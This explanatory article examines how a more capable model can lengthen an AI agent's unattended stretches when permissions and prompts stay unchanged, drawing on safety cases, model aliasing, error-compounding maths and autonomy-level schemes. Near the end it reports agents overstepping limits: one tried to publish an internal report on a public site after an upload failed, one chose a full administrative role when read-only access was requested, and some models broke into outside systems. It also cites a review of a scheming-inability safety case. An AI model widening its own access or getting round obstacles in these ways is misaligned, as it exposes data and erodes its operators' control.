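# How a better model makes an AI agent more autonomous under unchanged settings

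## What can change when the settings stay the same

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model is the trained component, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools. Ordinary software called the scaffold (many developers say "harness") carries out these requests, returns the results to the model, supplies its instructions and memory, and applies the rules for stopping. To fix a bug, an agent might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the output and edit again. Each of these steps is an action, and the model chooses the next one based on the result of the last.

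Because the model chooses the agent's actions, the scaffold alone isn't enough to predict how the agent will behave. If an organization switches to a more capable model but keeps the same software, permissions and instructions, the agent may finish longer tasks and turn to people less often. Whoever judged the old arrangement safe then has to decide whether that judgment still holds, and what kinds of change should prompt a reassessment.

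Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and noted that even leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and use of tools. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, Anthropic defined an agent less strictly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition has the advantage that someone can apply it by looking at the system.

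The settings are everything about an agent that its deployer, the organization using it, formally fixes. They cover the agent's tools, the files and systems those tools may reach, the standing prompt, the actions that need a person's approval, and any budget of steps, time or money. People disagree about whether the model version is also a setting.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) divides a deployed system into eleven components: two human roles, the scaffold, prompt assembly, memory, access policy, the gateway to the tools, monitors, logging, incident response and the language model. The paper is an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language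 model. Replacing the model changes that one component and leaves the other ten in place.

### Capability, permission and use

A human contact is any point at which a person approves, answers, corrects or interrupts the agent. The unattended stretch is the number of actions, or the time, between one contact and the next. Anthropic measured something close to this in Claude Code, its coding agent, by timing the agent from when it began work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. A faster model fits more actions into the same minute, so neither time nor the number of actions is a good measure of the other.

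The reasons for contact between the agent and the user matter more here than the time between contacts. Anthropic had a model sort half a million completed turns by the reason the agent stopped. In 35% it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify a vague request, in 12% because credentials were missing, and in 11% to request approval. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Most of these contacts come from the model's judgment that it needs something or a person's judgment that the work needs steering, rather than directly from a rule in the settings.

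People often use "autonomy" to refer to three different things. Capability is what the model can do. Permitted autonomy is how far the settings and the organization's rules allow the agent to act without a person. Realized autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person in practice.

An AI system's permissions don't necessarily match its capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, points out that a system may hold broad permissions and still perform badly on long tasks. Another system may be highly capable but work under close supervision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching but has only a calculator as a tool, so it has a great deal of autonomy and can do very little with it.

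The difference between permitted and realized autonomy is easier to miss. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organization authorizes on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, agents carry out bounded tasks only when a person invokes them. At the highest, the organization delegates operational authority to agents within set policies. In the middle, agents execute multi-step tasks under supervision, and people can interrupt and reverse the work. That description fits an agent that has contact with a person every five actions as well as one that has contact every hundred.

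The distinction between permitted and realized autonomy also explains why two sources seem to disagree. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement," and call it a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Anthropic holds that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and that it emerges from the model's behavior, the user's habits of oversight and the product's design. They can both be right, because Feng and colleagues are describing permitted autonomy and Anthropic realized autonomy. The settings limit what the agent may do alone, and a new model can change how much it does within that limit.

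A better model may not make an agent more autonomous. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and found that scaffolds and prompts tend to become dependent on the behavior of one particular model. A newer model can break the workflow, so some teams keep old models running beside the new ones. In a given scaffold, a model that is better on every benchmark might stall and call for help more than its predecessor did.

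### The maintenance agent and its safety case

A hypothetical company runs a software maintenance agent that works through bug reports and outdated components in the company's code. The company has frozen the agent's tools, permissions and prompt. A maintainer, one of the engineers responsible for the code, gets involved when the agent asks a question, when tests fail, when someone chooses to interrupt, and before any release to production, the live system that customers use.

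Of these four contacts, only the approval before release is certain to happen before anything reaches customers, whichever model is running. The rule that failing tests bring in a maintainer is also fixed, but how often it applies depends on how often the agent's code fails. The agent asks questions when the model judges that it needs an answer, and interruptions happen only if somebody is watching and dislikes what they see.

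Before approving the agent, the company found in its logs that a maintainer saw the work about every 20 actions. It wrote that figure into its safety case. This is a fairly long interval for a working agent, at least by the standards of 2025. Among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed between July and October of that year, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

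A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The argument relies on premises, which are statements about the system or its use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that engineers in such industries maintain the document from the start of development until the system goes out of service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says a safety case must specify the conditions under which its argument is valid.

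The part of the company's argument that concerns oversight might run like this:

1. A maintainer sees the agent's work about every 20 actions.
2. Twenty actions' worth of mistaken work is small enough for a maintainer to notice, understand and undo.
3. So a mistake is unlikely to grow, unseen, into something that the check before release would miss.

The first line, which is the premise at issue, describes how the agent behaved with one model. No setting enforces it, although it reads like a rule. If the company had set the scaffold to halt after every 20 actions, the line would stay true under any model, as long as the halt worked and someone checked when it happened.

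Now suppose the provider replaces the model behind the same product name. The new model asks less often and breaks fewer tests, so a maintainer sees the work about every 60 actions. The first line of the argument is then false, even though the permissions, the prompt and the release check haven't changed.

Nothing bad has necessarily happened, and the code may well be better than before, but the company's stated reason for thinking the arrangement safe no longer applies. The second line of its argument referred to 20 actions, and nobody has examined whether a maintainer can follow and undo 60. A maintainer may be able to, or the new model's lower error rate may more than make up for the longer gaps. The arrangement would then still be safe, but for a different reason. The company won't know until someone redoes that part of the argument.

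A few weeks without harm would not show that the firm's premises still hold either, because harm from software can arrive all at once. The DeepMind reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where in August 2012 one faulty code deployment sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. A firm that waits for harm before it revisits its premises may discover that they are wrong only through a very large loss. The reviewers warn that a safety case without a mechanism for keeping it valid "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

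A reassessment trigger is a condition that, once met, requires the organization to redo all or part of the safety assessment. The reviewers want every operational AI safety case to define such conditions, and give as examples model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment and new information about threats. Triggers also have to be selective, because a company that reopened the whole assessment at each small change would soon stop doing it properly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how AI systems change faster than they can be rigorously documented, and lists an overload of operational evidence as one obstacle to keeping a safety case current.

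### Whether the model is a setting

Did the company's settings change when the provider replaced the model? The answer depends on what the company chose to record.

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate applies to a specific operating environment and a specific set of technical specifications, which include the AI model, prompts and tools. A change to the environment or the specifications can invalidate it. Under this proposal, a developer who changes the model has to renew the certificate, although renewal may be faster if the update is minor.

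Other ways of describing an agent leave the model out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent's action space as the tools it has, the permissions it holds and the systems it can communicate with. A register of action spaces would show no change when the model is replaced. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that runs the agent. This is cheaper and safer than running the agent and observing it, but if the scoring does not include the model, replacing the model without changing the code will not change the score.

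The model an agent uses can change even when the setting that selects it stays the same. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a manual page for Claude Code, shows a settings file with two entries. One allows the agent to run a particular command. The other reads "model": "opus". The word "opus" is an alias, a name for whichever model the provider currently assigns to it. In late 2026 it referred to Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and to the older Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. Two companies with identical files could therefore run different models, and one company could run different models in spring and autumn without anyone editing the file.

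The alternative is a pinned version, a name that always refers to the same model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the company does not change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration behind an existing model ID, and that an updated model gets a new ID. But the request router, the safety classifiers and other systems around the model can still change, and Anthropic acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior.

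An engineer normally replaces a pinned model version by typing a new ID, which leaves a record that a reviewer can find. When an agent uses a moving name instead, the provider decides when the model changes. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases at every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and advises most production applications to use a specific stable model instead. Microsoft lets customers choose whether each deployment upgrades to every new default version, upgrades only when its current version expires, or never upgrades automatically. The last option only postpones the change, because the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the model. Customers on preview models have less choice, since Microsoft force-upgrades their deployments after at least 30 days' notice.

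A software update can also remove a pin. The first time Claude Code version 2.1.257 ran for users who connect directly to Anthropic, it replaced the pinned name of the model Fable 5 in their personal settings with the alias "fable". The startup screen showed "(auto-updated)" once. The update did not change names in project settings or centrally managed settings, so organizations that pinned the model centrally kept their pin.

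Microsoft's model router chooses a model for each request from a pool. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes an update that added new models to the pool and removed four that had reached end of life. Customers on the default configuration received the new pool without redeploying, while those who had restricted the router to chosen models did not receive the additions. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, said that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." The interface through which a company's software calls the model can stay the same while the choice of tools, the refusals and the patterns of failure change. The router names the selected model in every response, so a company that keeps those records can check afterwards which model handled each request.

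The maintenance company might have got its new model in any of these ways. An engineer may have chosen it after a week of testing, or it may have arrived overnight under an old name, with the only warning sent to an inbox that nobody on the maintenance team reads. The premise about 20 actions is false in both cases, but the company's own change log records the change only in the first.

The company could adopt any of three triggers for reassessment. The first is a change to anything on its list of settings, which may or may not include the model version. The second is a test result showing that the model behind the agent has passed a stated level of capability. The third is a change in the agent's observed behavior, such as how long it runs unattended, that takes it outside the range the safety case assumed.

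## How a better model works longer between human contacts

A long task is a chain of actions, and one bad action can spoil the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance that it completes t steps without an error is then p^t. Setting p^t equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives H, the number of steps the agent completes with probability s:

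H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The agent has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. For an 80% chance of success, the same two accuracies give about 22 and 223 steps.

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes the run ten times longer because the length depends on the error rate, which falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. A benchmark of single steps would show this as a gain of less than one percentage point. Run length increases very little when p is lower. For example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the agent from one step to 1.4.

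Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this formula and tested how closely real models follow it. They pointed out that p^t, usually read as a reason why long tasks fail, also makes small gains in accuracy valuable. Raising per-step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5% doubles the 50% run length from 64 steps to 128, and raising it to 99.7% doubles the run length again. A developer could therefore see shrinking gains on short tests while the length of task the model can finish keeps doubling.

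### What happened when models repeated an easy step

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. To check the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues built a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. At each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

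The test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step, so the extra size improved reliability rather than knowledge.

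Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To separate the effect of longer text from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns and controlled how many wrong answers it contained. With no wrong answers in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. It fell further as they added wrong answers. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make another, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length, at least for 100 turns, but they still self-conditioned.

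Earlier errors had little effect on reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of errors as after a clean one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly, and the models work through each turn without looking back at their old answers.

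In another test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition were equally reliable, the formula would give a step accuracy of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and about 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points would then make the run about five times as long.

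Adding numbers is very different from maintaining software, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks, and estimated that roughly 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it. That estimate relies on their reading of other people's annotations, so it is better evidence that the effect occurs in agents than of how common it is.

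A single p also hides differences between kinds of error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model process 400 records in a row without reasoning and scored separate parts of each answer. After step 200, the model was about six times as likely per step to make its first mistake in recognizing a repeated record. It never lost count of the records in those runs. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in every run. The software around a model can therefore change which errors appear, even with the same model and task.

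Current models still get worse over longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on building working 3D worlds in code. On one task, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code had fallen to about a fifth of their short-sequence level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem how much of such a difference to credit to the model and how much to the scaffold.

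### The half-life model and its limits

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) replaces steps with the time a human expert would need for the task. The hazard is the chance that an agent that hasn't yet failed will fail in the next minute's worth of expert work. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

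Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the half-life, for 90% about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth.

Ord fitted this curve to results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found that it fit them about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a half-life of 59 minutes, the curve predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, but METR estimated that the model reached 80% only on 15-minute tasks. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 80% length at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length, so agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant hazard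 predicts.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a curve that lets the hazard change over time, and the best fit for every model had a hazard that fell as the task went on. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* attributes the improvement from one model to the next to a lower hazard throughout the task, and reports that the hazard's rate of decline hardly changed. Ord also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the length of task an agent can finish 99% of the time.

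The apparent decline in risk may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at each step and the other half 1%. The agent will complete 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks. If every task had the same constant risk per step, a 63% completion rate at ten steps would imply about 39% at twenty. The averages therefore make the risk seem to fall during a task, even though it stays constant within each one.

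Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't show whether the hazard changes during a task, and used repeated runs of the same task instead. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a task about as often as it succeeds on one run of a task twice as long. Two successes should be rarer than that if the hazard falls during a task, and more common if it rises.

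None of Zhao's main analyses gave evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even the result from the older release relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and it could instead arise because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

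If the maintenance company's agent becomes more error-prone late in a run, the company can't estimate the risk at action 80 from stretches that ended around action 20.

### How often a person becomes involved

An agent can keep working unattended after a mistake that no test catches, even though the mistake spoils the work. It can also stop to ask a person a question when nothing has gone wrong. Predicting how long an agent will work unattended therefore requires knowing how likely each action is to bring in a person, and for what reason, as well as how accurate the model is.

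In the maintenance example, the agent has contact with the maintainer before the final release check when a failure reaches the maintainer, the agent asks a question, or the maintainer interrupts. If at most one of these happens at each action, the chance of contact per action is the sum of their chances. If that sum also stays constant, the average number of actions between contacts is one divided by it. The replacement model described earlier, which had contact with a maintainer every 60 actions, would have a chance of about 1.7% per action. The table compares the company's original model with a stronger replacement. All the percentages are illustrative.

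| Chance per action | Original model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| A failure reaches the maintainer | 3% | 0.4% |
| The agent asks a question | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| The maintainer interrupts | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Any contact | 5% | 1% |
| Average unattended stretch | 20 actions | 100 actions |

The average understates how much more common long stretches become. With the same permissions and prompt, the share of stretches lasting beyond 100 actions rises from about one in 170 with the original model to more than one in three with the stronger model.

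A better model can lower the failure rate both by making fewer mistakes and by repairing more of them before the tests catch them. Suppose the original model makes mistakes on 5% of actions and repairs two in five of them, which leaves the 3% in the table. If the stronger model makes mistakes on 2% of actions and repairs four in five, 0.4% remains. Fewer mistakes cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.5, and better repair cuts it by a further factor of three.

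Some evidence suggests that models get better at correcting their mistakes as they improve. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that newer models were much better than an older GPT-4 model at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. But a larger model isn't necessarily better at this. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning problems, argues that scaling makes single steps more accurate but doesn't by itself stop errors from accumulating. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that judged one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked ahead and judged whole sequences of steps recovered consistently, wherever the first error occurred.

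The fall in questions from 1.5% to 0.4% is the least certain part of the example. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same office tasks, with some of the instructions removed and the same tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

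Newer models vary just as widely in how often they ask questions, even when they do tasks about equally well. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in one browser scaffold with identical tools and limits. Simulated users asked the agents to do tasks such as booking a stay or sending an email. Grok 4.6 asked a question in 2.8% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra in 53.5%. Yet when given the original, complete instructions, each of the three met between 67% and 69% of the requirements across all the tasks.

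How readily a model asks seems to depend at least as much on how its developer trained it as on what it can do. In the maintenance example, a stronger model that still asked on 1.5% of actions would average 48 actions between human contacts instead of 100. If it asked three times as often as the original model, its average stretch would be slightly shorter than the original's, despite its far lower failure rate.

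Why a model asks fewer questions also matters to the company. The model may have learned to find the answers in the code, or it may be guessing. Either way, the time it works between human contacts grows by the same amount. Gemini 3 Flash's lack of questions on tasks with missing information is hard to attribute to competence alone.

### Which stopping rules loosen

Deployed agents usually work under several stopping rules at once, and the first one to apply ends the stretch of work between human contacts. A better model affects different rules in different ways.

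| Stopping rule | Does it loosen as the model improves? |
|---|---|
| Approval of every action | No. Each action still waits for a person. |
| Approval of listed actions | The list stays the same. Contacts become rarer if the model finds routes that avoid listed actions, and more frequent if it reaches them sooner. |
| The agent's own doubt | Often, if the model can resolve more by itself, but training can push the other way. |
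| Failure | Yes. Fewer errors and better repair mean that the rule applies less often. |
| Time or budget cap | A cap on actions does not loosen. A cap on time or money lets through more actions if the model is faster or cheaper. |
| End of the task | Only if people hand over larger tasks. On the same task, a better model may finish in fewer actions. |

Claude Code has used more than one of these. By default, it asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. A better model doesn't formally relax that rule, but users approve 97% of requests and may not be examining each one.

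Somebody has to switch such a rule off, as Anthropic did for many customers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where an automatic classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. Customers who had pinned another default kept it. This was a change of settings, but how often the new mode goes back to asking the user depends partly on the model. Claude Code does so if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. A model that proposes fewer objectionable actions will reach that point less often.

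A cap on actions becomes more important as the other rules stop the agent less often. Suppose the maintenance company makes the scaffold stop after 50 actions and wait for a maintainer. With the original model, the cap would end about one stretch in 13, and the average stretch would be 18 actions. With the stronger model, the cap would end three stretches in five, and the average would be about 40 actions, compared with 100 without the cap. The company might have considered the cap a formality when it wrote the safety case, but it would now depend on the cap for most of its contacts with the agent.

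*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that stopped because they reached a set limit, not because they broke down. The agents repeatedly chose training data for another model, tested the result and revised the choice, usually for ten rounds. Of more than 500 rounds, fewer than ten crashed for reasons internal to the experiment, and none of those crashes derailed a session. When the researchers allowed longer sessions, average results kept improving up to 50 rounds.

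### Larger tasks and unused permissions

The lower chance of contact has little effect if jobs are short. In a job of 30 actions, the stronger model's average stretch is 26 actions, compared with 16 for the original model. In a job of 300 actions, the averages are 95 and 20. The company has to give the agent longer jobs to get most of the benefit.

People have reason to give an agent larger tasks once it starts finishing the ones they give it. A maintainer who used to ask it to replace one outdated component may ask it to replace all the outdated components in a service, and then to move the whole service to a new framework. These requests don't change any settings, and they stay within the permitted autonomy because the company never specified how large a task may be. Anthropic names more ambitious tasks as one reason Claude Code's turns get longer.

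A better model can also work longer between human contacts by using permissions the agent already had. Deployers often grant broad access because listing every command an agent may need is tedious, and an older model may never use most of it. The maintenance agent might have had permission from the start to read the build logs, query a test database and run its own scripts. If the original model couldn't combine these into a diagnosis, the agent asked the maintainer what had gone wrong. With a stronger model, the agent writes a script, finds the cause and carries on. The company's register of permissions is the same in both cases, but the agent no longer needs to ask the maintainer for a diagnosis.

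Such permissions are common. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a short program can issue almost any command. In practice, such a rule permits whatever the model knows how to write. Anthropic's new default mode suspends these broadest rules so that the classifier still checks the commands, but the rules apply again when the user leaves that mode.

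A model that is good at getting past obstacles may do so in ways nobody intended. In one case that the classifier stopped inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic didn't test whether earlier models would have tried the same, so these cases don't establish that the behavior grows with capability. They do show that an agent can respond to an obstacle by choosing wider access than the job needs, where a less resourceful one might have stopped and reported the problem.

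### Harder tasks and faster models

Larger jobs also tend to be harder, and agents ask people for input more often on harder jobs. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency. On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 31% of cases where the model had failed a complete, plainly worded version of the request, and in 26% where it had succeeded. On tasks that only required finding information, the figures were 7.5% and 2.9%.

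Harder jobs can cancel much of the gain. Suppose the maintenance company gives the stronger model jobs so difficult that failures rise to 1.5% per action, questions to 2% and interruptions to 0.5%. These total 4%, so the average stretch is 25 actions, barely longer than the original model's average on easy work. The agent is doing far more than before, but a log of its stretches would look almost unchanged. To measure the new model's effect on stretch length, the company would have to compare the two models on jobs of similar difficulty.

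A faster model can take more actions between human contacts without running for longer. If the original model took six seconds per action, its 20-action stretch lasted two minutes. If the stronger model takes one second per action, its 100-action stretch lasts one minute and 40 seconds. Measured by time, the stretch is slightly shorter, but a maintainer who looks in at the end has five times as many actions to check. Subagents, which are extra agents the main one starts to work in parallel, have the same effect because they fit more actions into each minute.

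## The case for reassessing when settings change

If the maintenance company had forced the agent to halt after every 20 actions, its premise would have stayed true under any model. The replacement model could work alone for longer because the company had set no such limit. In that sense the company decided how far the agent could go by itself, even if it did so by leaving a field blank. If the people who choose the settings determine autonomy, it seems natural to redo the safety assessment when they change a setting, and only then.

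This view also has practical advantages. An auditor can read a configuration file in an afternoon, and the software can refuse any action the file rules out. A change to the file has an author and a date, and a company can require a review before it takes effect. That is hard to arrange with test scores or behavior logs, because a score has a margin of error and a log exists only after the agent has acted. A rule about settings also works well in a contract or a statute, since everyone can tell in advance what would break it.

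### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. To support this, they describe five ways to build an agent with the same model, tools and computer, each named after the role left to the user. In every version, the user asks the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for search queries or summaries. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the work and asks the user about preferences and direction. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs approval for a consequential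 action. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

The same model fits all five designs in the example, so a developer can use a capable model without building a level 5 agent. To get one of the autonomy certificates described earlier, a developer would submit an "autonomy case," modeled on a safety case, to argue that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. An outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

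The maintenance agent is roughly a level 4 agent. It involves a maintainer when it is stuck, when tests fail and before a release. It stayed at level 4 when the model changed, because the level specifies the reasons for contacting a person but not how often they come up. Feng and colleagues also leave some of the timing to the model. They suggest that a level 3 agent could use its model's reasoning to decide when to consult the user, and they list as an open question how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions need approval.

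Their proposed method for measuring an agent's level, however, does depend on capability. In an "assisted evaluation," the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluators run the tasks again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

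Suppose the maintenance agent needed advice to pass the evaluation with its old model but needs only approvals with the new one. Its measured level has risen from 3 to 4, although nobody redesigned the agent. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' view that capability can influence autonomy. But after an upgrade, the level an evaluator measures can differ from the level the developer designed for. Rerunning the evaluation would reveal the difference, and a company could sensibly treat the result as a reason to reassess. The company would then be relying on a test of what the agent can do rather than a record of its settings.

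### Scoring the code without running the agent

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* avoids that problem by not running the agent. Researchers from GitHub, Microsoft, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) instead read the orchestration code of applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They gave each of five attributes one of three scores, with a higher score meaning more autonomy. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight.

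The table gives the criteria in simplified form. The last column applies them to the maintenance agent, assuming it can run its own scripts inside a container (a closed-off software environment), has no cap on its actions and keeps logs.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools set up in advance | Can run arbitrary code | Higher |
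| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine | Middle |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | Flexible, with no limit | Higher |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop, or a mixture | Never consults the user | Middle |
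| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Middle |

A rater scores an application by searching its code for particular flags. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can set the "human_input_mode" parameter to "always," "terminate" or "never," which correspond to the three scores for human involvement. If the developer has set no maximum number of rounds, the application scores "higher" on orchestration.

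Three researchers scored ten applications this way and then agreed on a result for each. Eight of the ten got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for human involvement, meaning at least some of their agents never waited for a person. The researchers also found a specific risk in one application, Composio, which consistently overrode AutoGen's default and ran code outside the protective container.

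Although the raters read the same code, their agreement was only 0.64 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. What an agent can do is perhaps the most basic thing an audit of settings should establish. It was hard to score because developers add their own tools and combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so some of the agent's abilities come from code that the flags don't cover. Access can also come from outside the code. In incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026, a misconfigured test set-up left its models connected to the internet when the testers believed they were not, and the models broke into real outside systems.

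No flag covers the model, so the upgrade wouldn't change the maintenance agent's column. The researchers acknowledge leaving out attributes that depend on the model, such as how specific the agent's goals are, and they warn that reading code can't reveal behavior that emerges only in use.

Even when settings do change, the scores can be too coarse to reflect it. Any limit above one round counts as "middle," so a developer could raise it from 20 to 500 without affecting the score. The researchers face a similar problem in scoring human involvement. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on a finer assessment of the actions. The maintenance company's main concern is how much the agent does between approvals.

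### Permission and capability on separate scales

Staff at the oil company ExxonMobil wrote *Separating Capability from Permission* to help their company decide how much to let its agents do. They rate each system on two scales. The allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5) is what the organization authorizes the system to do, and the autonomous capability level (C1 to C5) is what it can technically do.

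| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out one bounded task when a person calls it | Recognizes patterns or does simple reasoning |
| 2 | Recommends, while people carry out the work | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | Carries out multi-step work under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines |
| 4 | Pursues goals within constraints, without approval of each step | Plans and completes open-ended work, given only a goal |
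| 5 | Makes operational decisions within policies that people set | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts |

Reviewers begin with capability, which sets a ceiling on permission, so a C3 system can operate at A3 at most. They then apply the company's existing risk assessment to the proposed level, which covers factors such as how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. If the risk is too high, they lower the permission. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system or abandon it.

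ExxonMobil has applied this to two working systems. One finds gaps in drilling sensor data, diagnoses the cause and starts jobs to fill them. It rates C4, but the company holds it at A3 because such a job, run without oversight, could corrupt other data downstream. The other answers questions for oil field engineers, who have about 20,000 unstructured reports a year to review. It rates C3 and operates at A2, so it only gives advice. An engineer can reject bad advice about equipment size, but can't easily undo the mistake once the equipment is down a well.

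The oil field system is about the best case for relying on settings. If ExxonMobil gives it a better model, its capability may rise to C4 and the ceiling on its permission will rise too, but its permission stays at A2 until someone changes it. The agent may give better advice, and engineers may come to trust it too much, but it still can't do anything to a well.

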